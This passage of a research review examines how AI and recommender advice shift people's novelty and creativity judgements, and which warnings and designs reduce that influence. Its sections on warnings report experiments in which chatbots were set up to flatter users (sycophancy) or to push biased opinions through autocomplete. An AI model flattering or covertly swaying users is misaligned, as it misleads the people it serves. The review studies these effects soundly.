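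These reports count against the idea that people are generally unaware of the influence of AI advice. Asking after each case meets the criterion of immediacy, and offering a list of possible influences makes the question more sensitive than an open one. But seven is a small share of the 158 people who wrote comments, and the difference between five and two is too small to show that a single recommendation makes people more aware of its influence. A conscientious physician might also be expected to say "It made me think harder", so the reports may reflect a plausible theory of the kind Nisbett and Wilson described. To rule this out, researchers would have to check whether physicians who reported thinking harder took longer over their decisions or improved more on poor advice.

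### A measure for novelty ratings

The kinds of unawareness call for different evidence, and none of these experiments tested whether people overlook a cue altogether:

| Study | Did people miss an effect on them? | Did they misjudge its size or direction? |
|---|---|---|
| Nisbett and Wilson (stockings) | Probably, unless position only set the order of comparison | Not tested |
| Herdagdelen and colleagues | Possibly; nobody asked them directly | Possibly, especially for the final recommendation |
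| Glickman and Sharot | No | Yes, the relative size |
| Wang and colleagues | Unclear | Probably the size |
| Sabour, Liu and colleagues | Not shown | Not shown, though most seem to have missed the adviser's aim |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | Some noticed one | Not tested |

The evidence therefore best supports the view that people underestimate the size of an influence. We should also expect this for an effect as small as the one in the SocialMuse experiment. To notice that she had given two or three ideas an extra point, a participant would have to know what she would otherwise have given each one, and people's ratings probably vary by more than that from one day to the next. She could miss the effect even if nothing in particular prevented her from knowing the causes of her judgements.

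Researchers could also measure awareness in the experiment that randomly shows or hides SocialMuse's choice of peers to find the true average effect for comparison. Right after a participant submits her ratings for a round, the system would hide any recommendation and ask which peers, if any, it had recommended. In rounds with a recommendation, a participant who knew that there were two recommended peers but guessed which ones would name both correctly one time in 15. Participants who do no better than this may not have noticed the recommendation.

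The system would then show the recommendation again, next to the ideas and her ratings, and ask: "What would you have given each of these ideas if its author had not been recommended?" For each idea,

perceived influence = the rating she gave − the rating she thinks she would have given.

Participants' estimates are in the same units as the true effect, so the two averages can be compared directly. If the true effect is 0.042 and participants report an average of zero, they are missing it. If they report 0.02, they are aware of it but underestimate it by about half, and if they report −0.02, they have the direction wrong. Participants should be allowed to answer in fractions of a point, since someone who was hesitating between a 3 and a 4 may know only that the recommendation settled the choice.

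The question meets the criteria of Newell and Shanks fairly well. It concerns the ratings themselves, and participants answer it immediately after rating, with the same material in front of them. It is weakest on reliability, because a participant may not want to admit that a label swayed her, or may invent an influence because the question implies one. The researchers could ask the same question of outsiders who read a description of the task but never rate anything. If participants' answers are no more accurate than the outsiders' guesses, the participants are probably reporting a theory about recommendations in general.

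The comparison would work for groups but not for individuals. Each participant rated about 59 ideas by recommended peers and 117 by others. If ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, her own gap between the two has a standard error of about

√(1/59 + 1/117) ≈ 0.16,

nearly four times the size of the average effect. So nobody could tell a particular participant that she was wrong about herself. But researchers could divide participants into those who reported an influence and those who didn't, and check whether the recommendation had a larger average effect on the first group. This needs a large sample, since it means detecting a difference between two already tiny effects.

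The questions could also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Someone who has just said how much a recommendation swayed her will probably rate more carefully in the next round. The simplest remedies are to ask only after the last round, or to ask a random half of the participants throughout and compare their ratings with those of the other half.

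## Whether the effect extends to people's own ideas

SocialMuse participants never rated the novelty of their own ideas, so the 2024 experiment doesn't show whether recommendations would change such ratings. People remember, or think they remember, how they came up with their own ideas, and they may want those ideas to be good. The effect might therefore be larger, smaller or reversed when people rate their own ideas instead of their peers'.

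Most studies of AI and creativity ask people about confidence, ownership or memory, and their results can't simply be carried over to judgements of novelty. Suppose a participant listing uses for a shoe reads a peer's suggestion of a hamster bed and then adds a kitten bed. She can judge how novel the kitten bed is, how good she is at this kind of task, how much the idea is her own, and where it came from. These judgements needn't agree. She might be certain that she thought of a doorstop by herself and still find it dull, or feel unusually creative without thinking any better of a particular idea.

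### Writers who rated their own stories

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, had 293 people write eight-sentence adventure stories. One group worked alone, another could request one story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. The writers then rated the novelty of their own stories on a nine-point scale. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some of the writers had been offered AI ideas.

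These outside readers found the stories more novel when the writer could request AI ideas, by 0.21 points with one idea and 0.31 with five. The writers' own novelty ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

This is weak evidence that AI suggestions leave self-ratings unchanged. Each group had only 95 to 100 writers, with one story each. If their ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, the study had roughly a one-in-five chance of detecting a rise of 0.31. Two influences could also have cancelled out if writers noticed that AI had improved their stories but marked them down because the premise wasn't theirs. Asking people to re-rate something they had already written would make it easier to isolate the effect on judgement. And GPT-4 gave these writers ideas to use, whereas SocialMuse only recommended other people.

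### Contrast and assimilation

Seeing someone else's work can change how a person judges her own in two directions. Contrast moves her judgement away from whatever she is comparing herself with, as when an average swimmer feels slow after watching a fast one. Assimilation moves it closer, as when she feels faster because the fast swimmer is her sister. According to research reviewed in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?* (Reich and Teeny, 2025), people usually show contrast when the other person seems moderately similar to them, but a comparison with someone better can raise their confidence when that person seems very similar.

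Reich and Teeny tested whether AI could serve as the "other person". In seven main experiments and four supplementary ones, with 6,801 people in all, they showed participants identical work and said that either an AI or another person had made it. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they thought they could do better:

| What participants saw | Confidence when AI was the supposed author | Confidence when a person was |
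|---|---|---|
| Joke | 3.71 | 3.24 |
| Drawing | 4.07 | 3.00 |
| Poem | 3.74 | 2.91 |
| Story | 5.00 | 3.90 |
| Cartoon caption | 3.77 | 3.05 |
| Factual paragraph about rain | 3.05 | 3.03 |

The poem was by Robert Frost. Participants also rated the author's ability lower when they believed the author was an AI, except for the factual paragraph, where they rated AI and human authors about equally. This fits a contrast effect, because people felt more capable when they compared themselves with an author they considered worse.

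The question about doing better concerns participants' ability, not the novelty of anything they have made. It is also comparative, so a participant's answer can rise because she thinks less of the joke, even if her view of herself hasn't changed. Reich and Teeny partly answer this objection. The label affected opinions of the author more consistently than opinions of the work, and the effect also appeared in supplementary studies where participants were asked about their ability without a comparison.

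In the cartoon experiment, 401 people then wrote their own caption and rated how funny it was. Those who had seen a supposedly AI-written caption gave their own an average of 3.52, compared with 3.16 for those who had seen a supposedly human one (p = 0.031). Three research assistants who didn't know which group each caption came from found no significant difference, with averages of 1.92 and 1.98. The label therefore seems to have changed how people judged their own work without improving it.

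That result is the closest to an inflated rating of one's own idea, but it is about funniness, and a joke can be funny without being new. Participants had also just said how confident they were of writing a better caption than the example, so some may have rated their own captions highly to be consistent. Because everyone in the main experiments saw an example, we can't tell whether the AI label raised people's confidence or the human label lowered it. The second possibility matters more for SocialMuse, which recommended human peers.

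The size of the effect may also depend on when researchers measure it. Reich and Teeny collected their data between June 2024 and February 2025. In two supplementary studies, people felt less confident when the researchers described the author, human or AI, as having more emotional depth or authenticity. If people come to think more highly of AI's creative work, comparing themselves with it should raise their confidence less.

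### Human paintings beside AI paintings

Contrast can also affect judgements of a third person's work. In experiments with 789 and 709 people, Horton, White and Iyengar showed each participant two paintings (*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, 2023). When the second painting was labelled as human-made, participants rated it as more creative if the first was labelled as AI-made than if both were labelled as human-made. The average ratings were 4.85 versus 4.62 in the first of these experiments and 5.14 versus 4.95 in the second.

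Unlike Reich and Teeny, Horton and colleagues asked about novelty. Their creativity score averaged four ratings: how creative, novel and likable a painting was, and how suitable it was for sale in a gallery. The article's main results don't separate the four. If only the novelty rating had changed in the second experiment, it would have had to rise by about 0.76 points to lift the average by 0.19. It is more likely that several ratings rose a little, and novelty may or may not have been among them.

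The participants looked at strangers' paintings, so neither experiment shows that an artist finds her own work fresher after seeing AI art. But the experiments do suggest how a recommendation might affect how someone judges her own ideas. Horton and colleagues' AI label lowered the standard of comparison, which made the human painting look better. SocialMuse describes a peer as "Recommended for better inspiration", which raises the standard. If contrast applies here, the participant's own ideas should look slightly staler to her. But if she concludes from the recommendation that she and the peer think alike, she may think a little better of her own ideas too.

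### Experiments in which confidence fell

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) used almost the same task as SocialMuse. Its 460 participants had two minutes per object to list unusual uses for things such as a tyre or a pair of trousers. In the first three rounds, some saw seven uses from a language model, some saw seven general strategies from it, and some had no help. Everyone then did a final round without help.

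Before and after the task, participants estimated what percentage of people they were more creative than. The average started at about 48% and fell in all three groups. Since it also fell for people who had no AI help, the most likely reason is that the task was hard. The result doesn't contradict Reich and Teeny's, because Kumar and colleagues compared AI help with no help, not an AI author with a human one. They used software to score the originality of participants' ideas, but didn't ask participants to rate the novelty of their own ideas.

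*The Neurophysiological Paradox of AI-Induced Frustration* (Zhang, Wang and Li, 2025) describes a smaller experiment in which 58 design students with no programming background spent three hours coding an interactive poster, half of them with a language model's help. The students using AI finished less confident in their creative abilities than they had started. Their lower confidence may have been justified, since experts also rated their posters as less creative, and errors in AI-generated code left two of them with nothing to submit. The article's figures need some caution, because it reports a significant difference in the experts' total scores, but the means and standard deviations it gives imply a difference well short of significance. The confidence scale had four questions about abilities such as solving problems creatively, and none about whether the student's own poster was novel.

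*Generative AI in creative education*, a 2026 study of students' artwork, found that students who used AI were more confident in the quality of the finished piece and more willing to display it, but not more confident in their own creativity. Students were more confident in pieces with a higher reported share of AI-generated content, but outside assessors saw less of the student's authorship in those pieces. These are associations, so students may have used more AI in pieces they already liked.

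### Ownership and source confusion

People seem to feel less responsible for ideas they produce with AI. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (Mikeda, 2026) cites an experiment by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski in which people who brainstormed with ChatGPT gave themselves 48% of the responsibility for their ideas, compared with 64% in a control group. But ownership isn't always lower. About half of the analysts who worked with Claude Code considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

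Comparison can also change how people divide credit between an artist and an AI. Horton and colleagues showed 527 people a painting that an artist had supposedly made with an AI. Participants attributed 54% of the effort to the artist if they had just seen an AI's painting and 37% if they had just seen a person's. These percentages don't measure how novel participants thought the painting was.

A person can also claim an idea because she has forgotten that someone else gave it to her. Source confusion is misremembering whether an idea came from oneself or from someone or something else. People don't reliably remember where an idea came from, so they infer the source from clues, such as how the idea looked on the page or how much effort it took. When those clues are weak, they rely on how familiar the idea feels or how easily it comes to mind. Psychologists had already found that people who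 brainstorm together sometimes claim each other's ideas without realising it.

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested whether the same happens with AI. They had 184 people propose solutions to eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then write a sentence about each idea. Participants had a chatbot's help with half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and said where the ideas had come from:

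| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% |

When people had written a sentence about the chatbot's idea, they mostly claimed the idea as their own, so they identified its source less accurately than a coin toss would. Their confidence in these answers averaged 80 out of 100 and was slightly higher when they were wrong.

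The way Zindulka and colleagues tested memory probably made participants more likely to mistake the AI's ideas for their own. They showed participants the sentence but not the few keywords that made up the original idea. More than half of the participants said they had used clues such as writing style, and someone who recognised her own style in the sentence could easily conclude that the idea was hers too. Showing the keywords might have made this mistake rarer in the experiment, but it may also be common elsewhere, because people often reread AI ideas in their own words.

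### How a forgotten source could make an idea seem more original

Zindulka and colleagues didn't ask how original the ideas seemed, so any effect of source confusion on novelty ratings is a hypothesis. For example, a participant might read six peers' uses for a shoe, including one peer's suggestion of a hamster bed. Beforehand, she considers it equally likely that 20 in 100 people would name this use or that only 1 in 100 would. If she remembers that one of the six peers named it, her best estimate should be about 18 in 100. If she later mistakenly believes that she thought of it herself and that none of the six did, her estimate drops to about 5 in 100, and the idea seems much rarer to her.

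Her estimate changes only if she leaves herself out of the count. One person in seven had the idea, whether that person was the peer or, as she now believes, herself. A careful reasoner would treat her own supposed discovery as evidence that other people could make it too, and her estimate would stay the same. People probably don't often reason this carefully about their own ideas.

Even careful reasoners could overrate an idea's novelty if they forget that it came from a chatbot. A chatbot may give many people similar suggestions, so knowing that it supplied the idea is a good reason to suspect that others have it too. People could also underrate their own ideas by mistakenly attributing them to the chatbot. When the chatbot had written the sentence about a participant's own idea, participants misidentified the idea's source about a third of the time, and some may have dismissed a good idea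 as a result.

A correlation between source confusion and high self-ratings wouldn't show that the confusion raises the ratings, because people may be more inclined to claim ideas as their own when they already find them original. Researchers would need to record what people thought of each idea before they forgot where it came from.

### What one person can see of a shared suggestion

Even someone with a perfect memory may misjudge how rare her idea is. Kumar and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between ideas that are new to the person who has them and ideas that are new in history. Mikeda applies a similar distinction to AI. A user can tell whether an idea is new to her and whether it is well expressed, but not whether other users would produce much the same idea.

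Suppose a chatbot gives 50 out of 100 people the same suggestion, a story about a lighthouse that moves at night. Each of them sees exactly what she would have seen if she were the only one to receive it. She may know that chatbots repeat themselves, but she can't tell from her screen whether this story is one of the repeats. Comparing it with her own earlier work won't help either, since it may be unlike anything she has written.

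The outside readers in Doshi and Hauser's study had a similar problem. Stories by writers who could request AI ideas were more alike than stories by writers working alone, according to a computer measure of similarity in meaning. Yet readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more novel. Each reader saw only six stories, two on each of three topics, which is far too few to notice similarity across the whole group. A rating can accurately reflect how much a story surprised the reader but give little indication of how many similar stories exist.

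Mikeda argues that current AI tools give users no reason to ask whether others have the same ideas, but the paper offers a framework and no new data to test it. Not all systems push people towards the same ideas. SocialMuse considered which peers others were following, and its groups produced more distinct ideas than the control groups. A participant who believed that its recommendations would lead her to rarer ideas might have been right on average, but she couldn't have checked this from her own list.

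### An experiment on people's own ideas

To find out whether recommendations change how people see their own ideas, researchers could have participants rate those ideas before and after the recommendations appear:

1. The participant spends three minutes listing uses for a shoe. She then rates the novelty of each from 1 to 5 and guesses how many people in 100 would name it.
2. She reads the lists of six peers. For a random half of participants, the word "Recommended" appears beside two peers picked by lottery. The other half see the same lists without it.
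3. With her first answers hidden, she rates and guesses again for the same ideas.
4. She lists any new ideas and rates those too.

She repeats this for four more objects. At the end, she says what she would have given her ideas if the system had recommended nobody. A week later, she says which ideas came from her, and the researchers explain the lottery.

For the ideas she wrote before seeing any recommendation,

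effect of the recommendation = average change in rating with recommendations − average change without them.

The second group is necessary because reading six other lists may change people's ratings anyway. A participant who finds doorstops on three of them will probably lower her rating of her own doorstop idea. Since the ideas stay the same, a difference between the groups can't come from better ideas. Some people may repeat their first ratings from memory, so a random half of each group should rate only once, after reading the lists.

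New ideas need outside ratings, because recommendations might lead people to better ones. Terwiesch and colleagues provide a useful model. They collected 20 novelty ratings per idea from people who saw the ideas in random order and didn't know where they came from. With the same method, researchers could subtract the average outside rating from the participant's own and compare this gap between the groups. The main possibilities predict different results:

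| | Ideas written before the recommendation | New ideas: own rating minus outside rating |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Ratings fall relative to the group without recommendations | Smaller with recommendations |
| Assimilation | Ratings rise relative to that group | Larger with recommendations |
| No effect | Ratings change equally in both groups | The same in both groups |

A recommendation may affect a participant's earlier ideas differently from those she develops from a recommended peer's. Comparison with the peer might make her earlier doorstop seem stale, while a kitten bed she developed from his hamster bed might gain some of the credit he gets from being recommended. If source confusion also contributes, her rating of the kitten bed should rise further after a week, mainly if she has forgotten the hamster bed. Testing this would require a third rating when she returns.

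As with ratings of peers' ideas, the guesses would help show whether a participant has changed her mind about how rare her ideas are. Her answer about what she would have given without recommendations would measure her awareness.

The evidence from Horton and colleagues and from Reich and Teeny makes contrast a reasonable guess for ideas people have already written, but the effect could be tiny. Suppose each participant rates 30 of her own ideas twice, the change in a single rating has a standard deviation of 0.7, and the average change varies between people with a further standard deviation of 0.2. An experiment would then need about 500 re-raters per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.042, the size found for peers' ideas, and about 2,000 per group for an effect half as large. A smaller experiment that found nothing would rule out only larger effects.

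Outside ratings would add to the cost. Terwiesch and colleagues had each person rate 40 ideas. At that rate, getting 20 ratings for each of two new ideas from 1,000 participants would take another 1,000 raters. That would be impractical, but rating a random sample of the ideas would be enough to compare the groups.

Researchers could also include a third group whose members learn that the system has recommended *them* to other people. This would be the closest parallel to the 2024 finding. They might rate their own ideas higher for the same reasons they rated a recommended peer's ideas higher, or because they enjoyed the compliment.

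## Which warnings and designs reduce the influence

The simplest remedy for a biased rating is to tell the rater about the bias and let her correct it. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke argued in 1994 that she can do this only if she notices that something is distorting her judgement, wants to correct it, knows the direction and size of the distortion, and is able to adjust her answer by that amount. If any condition fails, she may leave the bias as it was, correct too little, or correct too much.

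Wilson and Brekke also reviewed experiments that forewarned people about a bias (quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias*, 2010). In some studies awareness removed the bias, but in others people corrected too little.

### How a warned rater can overcorrect

People can also correct too much. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993), in *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast*, had 83 students write down words while classifying tones as high or low. For some students, a few of the words meant "helpful", and for others they meant "dishonourable". The students then heard about Thomas, a research assistant who gives a desperate friend some questions from an exam. Just before the story, half of them answered questions that reminded them of the task with the words. They rated how likeable Thomas was on a nine-point scale:

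| | After words meaning "helpful" | After words meaning "dishonourable" |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 6.10 | 4.95 |
| Reminder | 5.60 | 6.95 |

Without the reminder, the kinder words raised Thomas's rating by 1.15 points compared with the harsher ones. With the reminder, they lowered it by 1.35 points. If the reminded students were correcting for the words, which Strack and colleagues think is plausible, their correction was more than twice as large as the 1.15-point effect.

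The researchers hadn't predicted this reversal, and each group had only about 20 students. The reversal also didn't appear when students described Thomas in their own words. This kind of priming has a poor replication record, so the experiment is better evidence that people can overcorrect than that they usually do.

A warned SocialMuse participant would find it hard to get the size right, because an average shift of 0.042 adds only about two and a half points in total to the 59 or so ideas she rated by recommended peers. If she takes a point off five of them, her ratings of recommended peers will be too low by about as much as they were too high before. If she takes a point off ten, her average error will be

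0.042 − 10/59 ≈ −0.13,

which is three times as large as the original error and in the opposite direction. She also doesn't know which ideas gained, so even a correction of the right total size would probably fall on the wrong ones. And if the 0.042 came partly from a selection effect, the recommended ideas deserved some of their higher ratings, and the right correction would be smaller still.

### Warnings about AI systems

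Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested warnings on people writing with a biased AI assistant. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that more than 2,500 people in two experiments wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some received suggestions from an AI that the researchers had biased towards one answer. On a scale from 1 to 5, their opinions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than those of people who wrote without it, more than ten times the shift in the SocialMuse experiment. Opinions shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions, and about three-quarters of those with AI help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

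A disclaimer that the AI could make mistakes didn't solve the problem. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they had informed people of the bias both before and after the task, and that "nothing helped". A warning beforehand can help people read more critically, but they may see nothing to correct if the suggestions seem balanced. People who learn of the bias only afterwards have to work out what they would otherwise have thought. Science News gives no separate figures for people who received a warning, so the warnings may have had some small effect.

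Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested more specific warnings about sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them even when they are wrong. The 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable. One group saw no warning. Another saw a banner above the chat saying that the chatbot was AI. A third group's banner added that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth group's also said that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

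The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their view of its objectivity, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The warnings did not significantly reduce people's belief that they were in the right or increase their willingness to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings can change what people think of an AI without reducing its influence on them.

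The evidence is mixed on whether warnings change people's opinions of the AI but not their judgements of the conflict. The explicit warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, which was statistically significant, and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 or 0.09, which was not. These effects are too similar to establish a difference. The 95% intervals also include reductions of up to about 0.20 in people's belief that they were right, and the researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 would be large enough to matter. There is stronger evidence that warnings failed to increase making amends, at least for the most severe warning, where the interval rules out an improvement of more than 0.09. Since every group talked to the flattering chatbot, we can't tell what share of the flattery's influence any warning removed.

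These warnings gave the direction of the influence but not its size, and people had to decide for themselves whether the warnings applied to them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept that a chatbot flatters others but doubt that it is flattering them.

Even people who notice an influence may not resist it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. Each stock came with a case for and against investing, and several rankings were defensible. The researchers had decided in advance which ranking the AI would argue for. For half of the participants, the AI tailored its arguments to their circumstances and values, while using the same evidence to support the same kind of recommendation.

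Personalised arguments raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking. People who heard them also reported feeling more influenced, but did not rate the AI as significantly more correct or trustworthy. With 120 people on each side of the comparison, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in these ratings.

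But people who feel influenced don't necessarily want to undo it. Someone who hears that a stock suits her retirement plans may be glad of the advice, and since there was no correct ranking, changing hers wasn't a mistake. The result shows that awareness alone doesn't remove an influence, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if people noticed an influence they didn't want.

### Labels, timing and questions

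A label can even coincide with a stronger influence. For *Creative Momentum Transfer* (2025), Fan, Liu and colleagues asked 247 people for ways to reduce plastic pollution in cities, over two rounds of five to seven minutes. Some saw suggestions from GPT-4 at the start, some saw them only in the second round, and a control group never saw them. The heading above the suggestions was either "AI-generated ideas" or "Ideas from others".

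Naming AI as the source made people feel more influenced by the suggestions, with an average rating of 5.36 out of 7, compared with 4.39 under the heading "Ideas from others". People who saw the AI heading also followed the suggestions more closely, with an average semantic distance of 0.61 between their answers and the suggestions, compared with 0.73. However, 64% of the people who saw "Ideas from others" suspected that the ideas came from AI. The experiment compared only these two labels, so it can't show what would happen with no label.

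In a larger experiment, labels made less difference. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, showed more than 800 volunteers example uses for objects such as a tyre or a shoe, then asked them for a use of their own. Labelling some of the examples as AI-generated had no overall effect on the creativity or diversity of people's ideas. The labels did affect how much people adopted the AI's ideas if they considered themselves uncreative, but not if they considered themselves highly creative.

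In Fan and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the suggestions early scored highest for creativity with expert judges, and those who also saw the AI label stayed closest to the suggestions. They averaged 6.01 out of 7, compared with 4.94 for the control group. People who saw the suggestions late scored in between and moved further from them. Delaying suggestions seems to reduce their influence, but also some of their benefit. However, people in the late groups had only one round to use the suggestions, so they may have kept more of their own ideas because they had less time to replace them.

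Another option is for the AI to ask questions. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, had 486 people find new uses for parts of a car, such as its cameras or speakers. Four experts from the car industry rated the ideas, and the researchers measured how much the ideas in each group differed from each other:

| Help from AI | Quality | Diversity | Feeling of ownership (1–7) | Mental effort (0–100) |
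|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Makes suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Rewrites the idea | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| None | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |

Ideas were best, but least varied, when the AI rewrote them. In a sample of 20 conversations, 90% of the people whose ideas the AI rewrote accepted the new version without developing it further. When the AI asked questions instead, quality improved about two-thirds as much and the ideas remained varied. Answering questions took more effort, but effort can't fully explain the improvement, because working with the AI's suggestions took almost as much and did not significantly improve quality.

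A version of SocialMuse based on this result might show the question "Which of these uses would you never have thought of?" instead of naming two peers. It is hard to predict whether this would influence novelty ratings less, since the question makes people think about novelty. Experts rated the ideas in both Fan and colleagues' experiment and this one, so neither shows how the designs affect participants' own novelty ratings.

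### Paying people to be accurate

Payment can give people a reason to resist bad advice. In the last of their experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues showed some of 853 participants an AI's wrong answers automatically, without waiting for them to ask. Some participants also gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, with no penalty for saying "I don't know":

| | "I don't know" | Correct |
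|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment for accuracy | 35% | 27% |
| No AI, payment | 39% | 27% |
| AI answer displayed, no payment | 1% | 7% |
| AI answer displayed, payment | 7% | 14% |

Showing people the AI's answer cut "I don't know" responses by 34 percentage points, and payment restored only six of those points. People with both AI and payment still answered wrong about 79% of the time, so they lost an average of about 39 cents over six questions. People with payment but no AI lost about 4 cents.

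Payment may work better if people keep it in mind. In an earlier experiment, the researchers explained the payments once, at the start, and the share of "I don't know" answers among people with access to AI barely changed. In the next experiment, they repeated the rule with every question, and the share rose from 2% to 8%. But they had also stopped asking people how confident they were, which may explain some of the increase.

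Researchers can't pay for accurate novelty ratings, but they could add a "can't tell" option to the scale. This would show whether a recommendation makes people more willing to judge ideas they would otherwise be unsure about.

### Rating first

Warnings and payments rely on the rater to resist an influence or undo it. It may be easier to change when the recommendation appears, how it looks, or what happens to the ratings afterwards. Nobody seems to have tested any of these changes as a remedy for biased novelty ratings. The closest test is the 2022 experiment with follower counts, in which one group rated ideas without seeing any counts.

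A recommendation can't influence ratings that a participant gave before seeing it. Some evidence suggests that the order matters. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written with an opinionated AI assistant, and analysed 1,291 writing sessions. Writers often started reading the AI's suggestions before they had finished working out their own ideas, then developed what the AI had suggested. They felt in control because they could always edit the text. Naaman, a co-author, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI.

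However, the first rating has to be final, or researchers have to keep it separately. Glickman and Sharot asked people whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then showed them an AI's answer and let them change their own. People changed about 33% of their answers when the AI disagreed, and almost none when it agreed. Rahman and colleagues' participants also all ranked the stocks before talking to the AI, so the experiment can't show whether ranking first made them harder to influence.

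Rating first suits SocialMuse well because its recommendations are about whom to follow next, so a participant doesn't need them while she is rating. The system could collect her ratings on one page and recommend peers on the next, which should preserve the recommendations' benefit of an extra 0.46 new ideas per round. The main drawback is that her ratings can't reflect any useful information about novelty that a recommendation contains. She may also remember that the system recommended a peer in an earlier round, so only her first-round ratings would be completely free of influence.

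### Hiding the recommendation during rating

A film site has to show its predicted ratings before people watch, because they are meant to help people choose a film. It can only hide the prediction later, when it asks viewers for their own ratings. Viewers lose little by this, since they have already used the prediction to choose, but they may remember it. In the 2013 television experiment, people who saw a made-up prediction before an episode gave ratings closer to it after watching.

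Waiting longer before asking for a rating might help, but *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers have rarely measured how long the influence lasts. A long delay also has a drawback, because people forget the film as well as the prediction, and someone unsure what she thought of the film may be easier to influence.

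### Presenting both sides

SocialMuse gave participants a reason to follow two of the peers but not the other four. It could instead give a strength and a weakness for each peer, for example that the peer's uses for a shoe are uncommon but several are close to the participant's own. This might make participants less likely to look only for strengths in a recommended peer's list.

There is little evidence that showing people opposing arguments reduces the AI's influence. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, participants had a case for and against every stock, and many still moved towards the AI's ranking. They might have moved even more without the opposing cases, but the experiment had no group without them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that chatbots could include several perspectives in their answers, but they did not test this.

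Two-sided advice takes longer to read and gives people less help in choosing. It can also mislead them when a peer's ideas are ordinary in every way SocialMuse can measure, because any praise would make the peer look better than he is.

### Changing the display

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Reducing Recommender System Biases* (2019), compared seven ways of displaying predicted ratings for jokes. They raised some of the system's real predictions by one star and lowered others by one star. The table gives the resulting gap in people's ratings, after subtracting the system's original predictions:

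| Display | Gap between raised and lowered predictions |
|---|---|
| Precise number | 0.80 |
| Vague number | 0.77 |
| Stars only | 0.67 |
| Stars and a number | 0.60 |
| Precise graphic | 0.49 |
| Vague graphic | 0.48 |
| Two-way signal | 0.45 |

None of the displays removed the influence, but the two-way signal reduced it by more than 40% compared with a precise number. Part of this reduction may be because moving a prediction by one star always changes a displayed number but may not always change a signal with only two values.

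A second experiment varied whether the prediction and the answer were each a number or a graphic. The gap was 0.79 and 0.70 in the two conditions where the forms matched, and 0.49 and 0.55 in the two where they didn't. A prediction seems to have more influence when people can copy it directly into their answer.

Showing recommendations without predicted ratings may reduce the influence most. The 2022 overview by Adomavicius and colleagues describes experiments with lists of top recommendations. When the lists included predicted ratings, people's own ratings moved towards them as usual, but lists without predicted ratings had no discernible effect on what people thought of the items.

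This is some reason to doubt that SocialMuse's recommendations, which also contained no numbers, raised novelty ratings at all. The comparison is loose, though, because those experiments measured how much people liked things rather than how novel they found them. An effect as small as 0.042 would also be easy to miss.

A simpler display gives the user less information. For example, a two-way signal doesn't show whether the system predicts that she will enjoy a film slightly or love it. SocialMuse already gives no score, so simplifying its display would remove less information but also bring less benefit. Its designers could remove the displayed reasons, or move the recommendation away from the peer's ideas and put it beside the button for following him. Removing the reasons would make it harder for participants to judge whether the advice made sense.

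### Correcting ratings afterwards

Researchers can also leave the display alone and correct the data. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems*, propose an algorithm that adjusts ratings after users submit them. A simple correction of this kind would reverse the rule for combining an impression with a signal:

own impression = (submitted rating − weight × displayed prediction) ÷ (1 − weight).

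Suppose the system displays a predicted rating of 4.5 for a joke, and a user then rates the joke 4. If the prediction has a weight of 0.35 in her rating, about the average in the earlier experiment with jokes, her own impression would have been (4 − 0.35 × 4.5) ÷ 0.65, or about 3.7.

The correction depends on an average, and people differ a lot. If this person ignored the prediction, her 4 was already right and the correction makes it wrong. Dividing by 0.65 also makes random errors in her rating about 50% larger. If she had good reason to trust the prediction, the correction removes useful information along with any bias. The correction also changes only the data, so she may still think more highly of the joke because she saw the prediction.

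The equivalent correction for SocialMuse would subtract 0.042 from every rating of a recommended peer's idea. Participants would keep the full benefit of the recommendations, but the correction would be justified only if the recommendations had caused the whole difference in ratings. If the recommended ideas were simply newer to the people rating them, subtracting 0.042 would introduce a bias.

### Withholding recommendations at random

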